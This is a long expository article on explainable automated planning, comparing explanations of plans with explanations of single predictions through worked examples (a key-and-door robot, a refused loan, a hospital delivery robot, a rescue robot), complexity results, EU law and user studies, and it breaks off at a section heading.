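# Explaining the plans of autonomous AI systems to their users, and why it is harder than explaining predictions

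## What a plan is, who asks for an explanation, and why

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing sequences of actions. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence leading from a starting state to a goal, and a plan is the sequence it proposes or carries out. Planners route trucks, schedule the work of spacecraft, switch transformers in electricity grids and steer underwater robots. The people who approve these plans, or who work beside the machines that execute them, often want to know why the planner chose this sequence when they would have done something else. Explainable planning is the research field that tries to answer them. It is part of explainable AI, whose best-known work concerns single outputs, such as the label a neural network attaches to a photograph.

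### A planning model small enough to check by hand

A planner works from a planning model, a formal description of its task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the standard notation, in which the model has five parts, ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the starting state, G is the goal, and C is the cost of each action. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, so any fact missing from the set is false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the system can perform it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false.

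Suppose a robot has to open a locked door. The model needs three facts: *key on hook*, *robot has key* and *door open*. At the start only the first is true. The goal is *door open*, and it does not matter what becomes of the other two. There are two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take key | key on hook | robot has key | key on hook | 2 |
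| open door | robot has key | door open | nothing | 1 |

The robot can perform an action *a* in a state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, if *s* contains all the action's preconditions. The next state is (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*), which removes what the action makes false and then adds what it makes true. The robot cannot open the door from {key on hook}, because *robot has key* is missing. It can take the key, which leads to {robot has key}, and then open the door, which leads to {robot has key, door open}. That state contains the goal, so the planner returns ⟨take key, open door⟩ at a cost of 3.

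A plan is valid if the robot can perform every action when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. The sequence ⟨take key, open door, open door⟩ is also valid, because the model lets the robot open a door that is already open. A more careful model would include the precondition that the door is shut. The sequence has a cost of 4, so it is not optimal. Three facts allow at most eight states, which a person can check by hand. Thirty facts allow more than a billion, so a person has to trust the planner or ask for an explanation.

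### Foils and contrastive explanations

Suppose someone watching the robot thinks the door is unlocked. Her beliefs about the task and the system are her mental model, which researchers in this field treat as her own version of the planning model. Her version has the same facts and actions, except that *open door* has no precondition. In it, ⟨open door⟩ reaches the goal at a cost of 1, so the robot's trip to the hook is wasted effort. She has reasoned correctly from what she believes. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out, a mental model of this kind represents a person's expectations, and the machine may be unable to execute a plan that looks good in it.

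Her question will be something like "why did you fetch the key instead of just opening the door?" The alternative she expected, ⟨open door⟩, is the foil. A contrastive explanation says why the plan was chosen over a particular foil. Here it only needs to say that opening this door requires the key, without mentioning costs or where the key was hanging. *Explainable AI (2017)*, a short paper urging AI researchers to read social science, gives the general form of these questions as "Why P rather than Q?" It takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the point that they are often easier to answer than a plain "why P?", because the explainer has to know only what separates the two cases, not the other causes of P.

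The idea is older than the computing literature. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which builds a formal account of such questions, traces it to the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in 1981. Garfinkel's example was the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This answer works if the foil is robbing grocers, but it doesn't explain why he robbed anybody at all.

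Users of planners also leave their foils partly unstated. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in their survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, note that the foils in "why is action *a* not in the plan?" are all the plans that contain *a*. In "why this plan?", they are all other plans. The survey also says that a good answer should let the user verify either that the foil does not solve the problem as required, or that it does but is no better than the plan offered. Plans may be compared by cost or by some other preference, and the user's criterion may differ from the planner's.

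*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) gives a delivery example that shows how easily a program can miss the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. Two packages have to go from A to two different towns, and the planner sends each in its own truck, finishing after 62 units of time. The user would like to keep one truck in reserve, so he picks the step that loads the first package into the second truck and asks for the first truck instead. When the planner starts afresh with that step forced in, it swaps the packages between the trucks. The new plan contains the action he named but still uses both trucks. Replanning from the moment after his action gives a one-truck plan that takes 104 units, which he can compare with the original. Borgo and colleagues describe working out which part of the context matters to the user as a challenging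 topic for future work.

### Three things that go by the name of explanation

The literature uses the word "explanation" for several activities, which causes some confusion. One is describing what a plan does, by translating it out of the planner's formal language, drawing it, or saying which step supports which, as in "The robot takes the key so that it can open the door." Such descriptions can be useful. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) mentions an electricity network in which a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step looks pointless unless one knows that it prepares for the evening peak, when the load is too high for the network to be reconfigured.

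Explaining why the planner chose a plan is different from describing the plan. An onlooker may understand that the key opens the door but not why the robot chose to use it. Fox and colleagues observe that someone who asks "why did you do that?" may want either kind of explanation. The questioner has probably lost track of the step's purpose if the plan is long, but if it is short, she more likely means "I would have done something else", and a description of the plan will only irritate her.

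An explanation can also be an account of how the search algorithm worked. Many planners choose their next step with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and a program could accurately report that *take key* had the lowest estimate. Fox and colleagues reject this as an answer for users because it uses the wrong vocabulary and "because it got me closer to the goal" states the obvious. They think a person who asks why wants knowledge that she believes the system has and she lacks. An account of the search seldom contains that knowledge, but a programmer needs such an account when the planner is slow or returns nonsense.

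The earliest explanations also reported the machine's own steps. The first expert systems, programs of hand-written rules meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, listed the inference rules that led to a conclusion. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) calls these lists trace explanations. They left out the system's general goals and its strategy. A second generation of expert systems displayed the strategy, and some researchers then asked for "deep" explanations, for which the system would have to work out what the user already knows. Interest then declined for a long time. In planning, David Smith discussed users' questions about the planner's choices in a 2012 invited talk, *Planning as an Iterative Process*. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI that dealt mainly with machine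 learning, and planning researchers responded with a burst of papers in 2017. Fox and colleagues listed questions that a planner should be able to answer. Pat Langley and colleagues used the name "explainable agency" for the ability of autonomous agents to explain their decisions. Model reconciliation, proposed the same year, explains a plan by correcting the user's mental model where it differs from the planner's.

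### How people explain things to each other

Most of these researchers also drew on Miller (2017). He read more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions of what a good explanation is. He focused on everyday explanations, which account for a particular event or decision, rather than scientific ones, which account for general relationships. The planning literature usually cites him for three properties of explanations.

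Everyday explanations are contrastive, in the sense already given. They are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and an explainer picks one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. Miller adds that cognitive biases influence this choice, so the finding describes how people explain things and is not advice on how to explain them well. Explanations are also social, in that they transfer knowledge in a conversation and the explainer fits them to what he thinks the listener believes. Miller's fourth finding is that probabilities "probably don't matter", by which he means that citing a statistic satisfies people less than citing a cause. Planning researchers tend to leave this one out, perhaps because the simplest planning models, like the one with the key, contain no probabilities.

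A selective explanation of a plan leaves out nearly everything in the planner's model, and a social one requires some estimate of the user's mental model before the system can say anything useful. Both requirements are plausible, but they rest on studies of people explaining things to people. To extend them to machines, Miller adopts de Graaf and Malle's argument that people give human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. Only studies with users of real planners can settle whether those users do expect this.

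### Why anyone wants a planner to explain itself

Sreedharan and colleagues report two objections to the view that AI systems should explain themselves. The first is that social networks make millions of recommendations and no user asks for the reasons. The second is that if AI systems become more intelligent than any human, making them justify obviously correct decisions will only hold them back. The first objection seems right about recommendations, since a user can dismiss a bad one at a glance, but it applies poorly to a plan that someone has to approve and that may fail halfway through. The second assumes that the system was working on the right problem. Sreedharan and colleagues answer that there is always a gap between what people want and the system's estimate of what they want, and that a planner can plan flawlessly for the wrong objective.

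The most practical reason to explain a plan is that somebody has to approve it. Borgo and colleagues remark that a planner's support is most relevant when it proposes something a domain expert would not have done, which is also when she has the most reason to withhold approval. She may be right to withhold it, because planners often cannot guarantee an optimal plan once a model includes durations and quantities, and a user who presses for her own alternative sometimes ends up with a better one. Two of the six questions that Fox and colleagues list arise after approval, while the plan is running: why do I need to replan now, and why do I not need to? If an unexpected current slows an underwater vehicle, for example, its operators cannot tell by looking whether its plan will still work.

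Almost every paper discusses trust, but usually too simply. Fox and colleagues, like Borgo and colleagues, write about building or engendering it. Users need calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability; an explanation that makes a user more confident in a bad plan does harm. Miller describes the field's "running hypothesis", then still unproven, that more transparent systems will leave users better equipped to understand and therefore trust them. Sreedharan and colleagues are more cautious. They note that users can be quite satisfied with a misleading explanation that matches what they wanted to hear, so they also ask that explanations be sound, meaning that the stated reason is the real one and the decision would change if that reason no longer held.

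An explanation can also reveal a mistake in the user's model or in the planning model itself. The onlooker was wrong about the lock. Somebody who asked why the three-step plan with two door-openings counts as valid would discover a missing precondition, which is a mistake by whoever wrote the planning model. In both cases, people usually ask because something surprised them. A surprising action isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who plays the best move on the chessboard, where we want an explanation because the move was good.

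Team members should need fewer explanations the longer they work together. After years together, people explain little to each other because each has a fairly accurate mental model of the other. Sreedharan and colleagues expect the same of people who work with one robot for a long time, and add that trust also lowers the demand for explanations. But a change to the robot's software may make both the mental model and the trust outdated.

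Explanations also support accountability after harm. When a system makes a wrong decision, or merely disagrees with a human, people want to know why, and those affected may want to contest the decision. Planners have an advantage here because executing a plan leaves a record of paired observations and actions, which investigators can compare with the planning model to see which assumption failed.

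### What the law asks for

Papers on explainable planning often cite European law as a motive, and some overstate its scope. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making that uses her personal data, at least where a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the regulation as covering all machine decisions that affect humans.

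The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data were used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation meets this duty. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The court's view of algorithm descriptions is much the same as that of Fox and colleagues.

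Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the deployer, the organisation using the system, must provide it, not the firm that built the system.

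It is now unclear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act as amended in July 2026 keeps 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement of the high-risk rules is limited to Chapter III, and Article 86 is outside that chapter. On a plain reading, then, the right already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, and for the uses that matter here they apply only from 2 December 2027. A court may have to decide whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

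Both laws apply to decisions about people, and neither was written with sequences of actions in mind. A robot's detour to a key hook is normally not a decision about a person. The AI Act lists software that sets priorities for ambulances as high-risk, and a patient who waited too long could ask why another call came first. It is much less clear whether she could ask about the forty steps of routing and crew changes that led to that order, although they may well contain the reason.

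### Who is asking

Chakraborti and colleagues sort the people who ask for explanations into three kinds. The end user works with the planner or is affected by its plans, for instance as a robot's human teammate. The domain designer writes the planning model, and the algorithm designer develops the search program. In their scheme, an account of the search suits only the algorithm designer. Explanations that refer to the planning model and leave out the algorithm serve end users and domain designers better, because people can check that a plan is valid, or has a lower cost than a foil, without knowing how the planner found it. Only end users need a mismatched mental model corrected, because the domain designer wrote the model that other people's are compared with.

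These roles are only a rough guide to what a person knows. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task itself, such as how to run a rover or load a cargo aircraft. Planning expertise is knowledge of how the planner represents and searches its task. People can easily have one without the other, partly because researchers try to keep planning models free of instructions to the search program, so that someone who understands the domain can write a model without understanding the planner. Drew McDermott summed up this principle as "axioms, not advice". The survey's category of end users includes both a flight controller with twenty years of domain expertise and no planning expertise, and a lay user with neither. The controller may object to a plan because the modeller forgot a constraint, while the lay user may never have heard of the constraints that the model does contain.

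Most people who build explanation systems know a lot about planning, but Miller doubts that this helps. He argues that those who understand a decision-making model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to a lay user, and he borrows the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to describe this situation.

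## A refused loan and a delivery robot's route: the two kinds of explanation compared

Many techniques for explaining a single output relate it to the inputs that produced it. Two invented examples, a refused loan and a delivery robot's route through a hospital, show how much these techniques help someone who wants to understand a plan.

### Two invented cases

A bank's program scores loan applications. It gives one point for each 1,000 of yearly income and two points for each year in the current job, subtracts two points for each 1,000 of debt, and approves any application with at least 30 points. One applicant earns 31,000, has had her job for two years and owes 4,000. Her score is 31 + 4 − 8 = 27, so the program refuses the loan.

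An explanation by feature weights lists what each input contributed: 31 points for income, 4 for the job and minus 8 for the debt. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 3,000 more or owed 1,500 less. She can check both explanations by hand, and the counterfactuals give her something to aim for. A lender with a neural network could offer explanations in the same form, but the applicant couldn't check them by hand.

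A hospital robot is in the storeroom, carrying clean linen for a ward two minutes away. It drives five minutes to the pharmacy, picks up a medicine for the same ward, drives four minutes to the ward and unloads everything. Loading and unloading take a minute each. A nurse who is waiting for the linen and doesn't know about the medicine asks why the robot didn't come to the ward first. The robot's plan takes 5 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 11 minutes. Going to the ward first would have taken 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 13 minutes, because the robot would then have had to fetch the medicine and come back.

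Feature weights explain a single output, so suppose someone applies them to the robot's first choice, driving to the pharmacy. Nearly all the weight would go to the fact that the medicine is there. This is correct, and the nurse didn't know it, but it only explains why the robot goes to the pharmacy at all. She asked why it went there first. It did so because her alternative would require an extra trip. That trip is part of a plan the robot never carried out, so it isn't an input to the decision and can't be given a weight.

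Counterfactuals explain the route better. If the medicine had already been on the ward, the robot would have gone straight there. If the linen had been due within five minutes, the robot would have gone to the ward first and fetched the medicine afterwards. But these counterfactuals change the task itself, whereas the loan's change an entry on a form, so whoever builds the explanation has to decide which parts of the task may vary.

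*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) turns this idea into a definition. Its inputs are a property the user would like plans to have, written in temporal logic (a notation for statements about the order of events), and a list of permitted changes to the task. The answer is a new task, reached by a minimal sequence of those changes. The existential version requires at least one plan for the new task to have the property, and the universal version requires every plan to have it. For "ward before pharmacy", the existential version requires no change, because the 13-minute plan was already valid. The universal version requires so much change that even removing the medicine from the goal would not be enough, since a plan with a pointless detour through the pharmacy would still be valid. Neither version shows the nurse that her order takes two minutes longer, because the definition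 leaves out the costs of actions.

### Where the extra difficulty comes from

A loan decision stands alone, whereas most steps in a plan serve other steps. The robot's drive to the pharmacy is useless without the loading, which is useless without the delivery. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, measured how such links affect explanations. They studied neural networks that steer an agent across a grid or a small robot through a room, choosing each move based on the current state. These networks do not plan, but each move affects the state in which they choose the next.

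To explain a single decision, Bassan and colleagues look for a sufficient reason. This is a set of input features that, when held at their actual values, guarantee the same output whatever the other features are. To explain a run of several steps, they look for a set of features at each step that together guarantee every action in the run, given the rules for how one state follows another. In their toy example, one input never changes between steps and is enough to determine the network's choice. Explaining two steps separately lists that input twice, and the second mention is redundant.

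The redundancy was large. In the grid task the network receives eight inputs at each step, and the researchers explained 931 runs of up to 14 steps. When they found the smallest reason for each step separately and combined them, the result contained 35 input values on average. The smallest reasons for whole runs contained 7, but took 39 seconds to find on average, against 4 for the step-by-step method. A more obvious method, which copies the network once for every step and treats the copies as one big classifier, finished within the time limit on only 29.8 per cent of the runs. The links between steps therefore make an explanation harder to compute but allow it to be much shorter.

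The robot's earlier actions can also make a counterfactual meaningless. "If the medicine were not on board, the robot would stay at the pharmacy" may be true of the choice to leave on its own, but the robot has just loaded the medicine, so it could not have been without it at that point. Bassan and colleagues call such cases spurious and use a verification program to filter them out.

The number of alternatives is also a weaker reason than it seems for thinking that plans are harder to explain. The loan has only one other possible outcome, while a robot that chooses among eight actions at each of ten steps has 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible sequences. But most of those sequences are impossible or don't reach the goal, and a user who has a particular foil in mind has already narrowed the alternatives to one. Explaining the loan can also involve many possibilities, because finding a counterfactual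 means searching through possible inputs. An application form with thirty yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2³⁰ ways, the same as the number of sequences for the robot.

The reason for a plan may also lie in a goal or fact that the user doesn't know, as with the nurse and the medicine. Predictions can have the same problem, and the difference seems to be one of degree. A loan applicant filled in the form herself and knows most of what went into the decision, but she may not know that an old unpaid bill is on her file. Sreedharan and colleagues show why the listener's knowledge matters with the example of a physician, who explains a diagnosis, itself a classification, one way to the patient and another way to a colleague. The problem is worse for planning models because they can contain hundreds of facts and rules that no user entered, and finding out which of them a user is missing is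 a computing problem of its own.

Even a user with the right model may be unable to see that a plan is the best one. The bank's refusal depends only on 27 being less than 30, whereas a plan is optimal only if no other plan is better. The nurse can compare two routes in her head, but a robot with twelve deliveries can make them in 479,001,600 different orders. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a gap in inference, separate from any gap in knowledge. They describe narrowing it by letting the user ask about particular alternatives or by giving her a simplified model, but neither method verifies that the plan is optimal. Where the planner cannot guarantee an optimal plan, an honest explanation can show only that the plan is better than the alternative she proposed.

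Finally, the world may change while the robot is carrying out its plan. Suppose the lift to the ward breaks down after the robot has collected the medicine. The explanation the nurse received five minutes earlier was correct, but it no longer accounts for what the robot does. A loan explanation can also become outdated, if the bank changes its scoring before the applicant has earned her extra 3,000, but the decision it explains has already been made. One way to avoid replanning after a breakdown is to compute a policy, which assigns an action to every state the robot might be in. However, a policy gives users far more to understand than a single plan.

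### What complexity theory can settle

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. A problem is in PTIME if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, but finding that evidence may take exponentially long. Σ₂ᵖ is defined like NP, except that the checker can also get the answer to any NP question in a single step. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems of a class are the hardest ones in it. Each of these classes contains the ones before it, and most researchers believe that each is strictly larger, but nobody has proved even that PTIME and PSPACE differ.

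Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this scale to compare classifiers. They considered classifiers with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and asked how hard it is to answer certain questions about one decision:

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features reverse it? | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
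| Do some *k* features or fewer settle it, whatever the rest are? | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features settle it? | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |

The top row covers finding the smallest counterfactual, and the middle row covers finding the smallest sufficient reason. In a coNP problem, the no answers have checkable evidence. The bank's score is a perceptron, meaning a weighted sum with a threshold, except that its inputs are amounts, while Barceló and colleagues use yes-or-no inputs. For a perceptron, it is enough to rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and try the top *k*. This ranking fails for a neural network because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Even checking a proposed reason then means ruling out that any combination of values for the remaining features would change the decision.

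Accepting reasons that hold only with high probability doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Wäldchen and colleagues showing that, for classifiers written as logical formulas, this version of the problem is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP^PP, which contains Σ₂ᵖ.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed planning models whose facts are either true or false, like the one with the key and the door. He proved that deciding whether such a task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether it has a plan of at most *k* actions. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. If actions have no preconditions, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, but few real tasks are like that.

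Planning is in PSPACE, even though the shortest plan can be exponentially long and a computer may not have the memory to write it down. Bylander proves this with a method that repeatedly halves the plan. To find out whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, the computer tries every state as the halfway point and uses the same method to check whether each half can be done in *N*/2 steps. The halving ends after about log₂ *N* rounds, and the computer only has to remember a few states for each. For a model with thirty facts, thirty rounds are enough, although the search would take impractically long. Bylander also shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, by translating the steps of any program with polynomial memory into planning actions.

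Barceló and colleagues took a decision as given and asked how hard it is to explain, whereas Bylander asked how hard it is to find a plan. For a classifier, the equivalent of finding a plan is computing the output, which is easy for all three kinds in the table. So although PSPACE is above every class in the table, Bylander's result does not show that plans are harder to explain than predictions.

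By the time the nurse asks her question, the planner has already found a plan. If she names a complete alternative, a program can quickly run through it step by step until a precondition fails or it reaches the end and adds up the cost. Questions are hard when the foil is a whole set of plans. If we add to any difficult planning task a high-cost emergency action that achieves the goal at once, a plan certainly exists. But to answer "why did you use the emergency action?", the planner has to solve the original task, because it must determine whether any plan avoids that action.

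How hard this is depends on how long the alternatives may be. If only plans of at most polynomial length in the size of the model matter, then deciding whether a better plan exists is in NP, because anyone who has one can prove it by running through the steps. The complexity class is then no higher than that of finding the smallest counterfactual for a neural network, and lower than that of finding the smallest sufficient reason for one. The nurse's hospital surely fits this case. By this measure, a neural network's refusal of a loan can be harder to explain than the robot's route.

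All these results describe the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most authors tie to human judgement. Their own table gives a reason for caution, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is computationally easy for perceptrons but NP-complete for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to read.

Planning is harder still for hybrid systems, which combine on-off events with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a robot's battery. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, points out that planning for them is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every task. When a planner finds nothing, there may be no plan, or the search may have failed because the problem is undecidable. If all facts are true or false, an exhaustive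 search that finds no ward-first plan proves that there is none. For a hybrid system, it may only be possible to say that the planner found no such plan. Sarwar's partial remedy is bounded reachability analysis, which works out what the system can reach within a fixed bound and can prove that no plan exists inside it. The questions in the table don't have this problem, since a computer could in principle try every combination of features.

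### The case that planners are easier to explain

Many planning researchers think their systems have the advantage. Chakraborti and colleagues quote the agenda of the field's own workshop, which contrasts model-based approaches with black-box learning and describes them as "well suited – arguably better suited – for an explanation". The argument is a good one, although a workshop on explainable planning could be expected to make it. Chakraborti and colleagues generally agree with it, but add that planning raises many more challenges than classification. Borgo and colleagues also think planning is well placed to meet demands for transparency.

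A planning model consists of facts and actions that people have named, such as *medicine in pharmacy*. A neural network develops internal representations that may have no translation into human terms, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, so an explanation of its output has to begin by finding words for them. An explainer can also test a reason by changing the problem and running the planner again. If it deletes the medicine from the goal, the robot goes straight to the ward, which confirms that the medicine was the reason for the detour. The explainer can use the planner itself for this test, so it doesn't need an approximation. Chakraborti and colleagues add that people habitually ask each other for reasons in planning tasks. They rarely do so for tasks of perception, and it is hard to imagine a satisfying explanation of how someone recognises a face.

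These are advantages of explicit models, though, and a single decision can have an explicit model too. The bank's points formula does. Conversely, a system can produce long sequences of actions without any model that a person could read:

| | Explicit model or formula | Learned neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | the bank's points formula | a credit-scoring network |
| A sequence of actions | the hospital robot's planner | a game-playing agent |

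The workshop compares the planner with systems like the credit-scoring network, which differ from it in both respects, so its claim can be true even if sequences are harder to explain than single decisions of the same type. The nurse's question is harder to answer than the loan applicant's if the bank uses a formula.

Whether the planner or the credit-scoring network is harder to explain depends on what "harder" means. If it means needing more computing, the planner is easier to explain when the user names a complete alternative plan as the foil, but may be much harder when she asks for proof that no better plan exists.

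How hard an explanation is to understand is a separate matter from how hard it is to compute. "It was also bringing a medicine, and a second trip would have taken two minutes longer" is easy to follow however long the computer took to arrive at it. Conversely, some planners can produce a certificate that a task has no plan, which another program can check. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that such certificates can be quite complicated and are not meant for end users. Researchers can't work out from a complexity result how much a nurse will understand, so they have to test explanations on people.

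Explanations can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reason isn't what produced the decision. Explicit models help most with this problem. If an explainer derives its reason from the planning model and confirms it by replanning, the reason is faithful to the planner, though it may still be wrong about the hospital if nobody updated the model when the pharmacy moved. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues observe that the popular explanation methods are heuristic and don't guarantee correctness. Their own method does, but it takes a lot of computation. When a language model writes out its reasons, the text may also not reflect what determined the answer.

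### Lay people and a game-playing agent

Game-playing agents are hard to explain both because they take a sequence of actions and because a learned network chooses those actions. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Early attempts to explain them borrowed heavily from image classification, especially the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input to which the network's output is most sensitive.

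Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four areas of the map each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. For each action *a* in a state *s*, the agent's networks estimate the future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*), and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching for a plan. The researchers divided the reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts, and trained a network for each, so that *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the sum of six estimates. Bars representing these estimates show what the networks predict the agent will gain and lose by each action.

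One group saw these reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's next attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts.

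The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F = 8.369, p = .005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = .086). Both comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they don't cleanly separate the effect of the bars from that of the maps. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the combination was needed to produce a significant improvement over the control group.

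The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's estimates. During training the agent sometimes attacked allies at random, and its estimates for attacking enemies still included penalties for attacking allies. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars.

The results for prediction were less encouraging, since no treatment made participants better at predicting the agent's actions as the session went on. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One participant in the control group correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined. But at another decision point, everyone who had only the reward bars was wrong. The important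 factor there was how much attention the agent gave to its own health, which the saliency maps could have shown them.

These participants were not AI experts, but 97 of the 124 had at least ten hours' experience of similar games, and the game was much simpler than commercial ones. The explanations also treated each move as a separate prediction. The bars showed how many points of each type the agent's networks predicted, but not which later moves would earn them, so participants who wanted to know where a sequence of attacks was leading had to work it out themselves.

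Other studies from the same period cast doubt on saliency maps. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people who saw saliency maps of a Pacman agent predicted its behaviour no better than people who saw ordinary screenshots. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed how researchers used the maps and found that many of their interpretations were subjective and impossible to refute. One paper had claimed that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

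The sufficient reasons of Bassan and colleagues don't have this defect, because a verification program proves that the listed inputs force the agent's actions. But the researchers judged them by size, correctness and computing time. Only a study like the one in Oregon could show whether a lay person could make sense of seven input values from a 14-step run.

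## A rescue robot whose map differs from its commander's

Researchers at Arizona State University studied explanations of whole plans in a simulated search-and-rescue operation. A human commander outside a damaged building directs a robot inside it. Both started with the same floor plan, but falling rubble has since closed some passages and opened others, and only the robot has seen which. Reporting every change would distract the commander, who has the rest of the operation to run, but if the robot reports nothing, some of its routes will look absurd to her. Under model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the user's mental model, the robot reports only the differences that make its plan look wrong.

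### Three routes on two maps

Suppose the robot has to reach a room at the far end of the building by one of three routes. The commander's map shows corridor A as open, at a cost of 4, and corridor B as blocked. The robot's map correctly shows A as blocked and B as open, at a cost of 6. A detour costs 9 on both maps. The commander also believes that a storeroom door on another floor is locked, but the robot knows it is unlocked. The robot's planner chooses B. The commander expected A, and she believes the robot is heading for a corridor blocked by rubble.

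*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this kind of situation. M_R is the robot's planning model, and M_H is the user's version of it. Each model is a set of elementary statements. For the robot with the key, one statement is "*open door* has the precondition *robot has key*". An update adds one statement to the user's model or deletes one from it, and must bring her model closer to the robot's. For example, the update "B is open" adds the fact that B is clear.

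Let *C*(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in a model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let *C**(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan π that is optimal in M_R. An explanation *E* is a set of updates, and it is complete if

*C*(π, M_H + *E*) = *C**(M_H + *E*),

which means that the plan is optimal in the user's model once she has accepted the updates. She may have had any other plan in mind as her foil, and none of them now looks better.

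The storeroom door doesn't affect any of the routes, so only the other two updates can change the commander's mind:

| What the robot reports | Cost of A on her map | Cost of B on her map | Cost of the detour | Route she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | blocked | 9 | A |
| "A is blocked" | blocked | blocked | 9 | detour |
| "B is open" | 4 | 6 | 9 | A |
| both | blocked | 6 | 9 | B |

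A model patch explanation reports all three differences, including the door. It is always complete because it makes the user's model match the robot's, but in a badly damaged building it could list hundreds of items. A plan patch explanation reports only the differences that affect actions in the plan, here "B is open". The commander now sees that the robot can get through, but she still believes that A is open and costs 2 less, so the plan looks wasteful to her. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with as few updates as possible, here "A is blocked" and "B is open".

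The 2017 definition counts any set of updates as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest possible cost in the user's model. "B is open" reduces that gap from infinity to 2, so it qualifies as an incomplete explanation. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for updates that close the gap.

### Searching through possible user models

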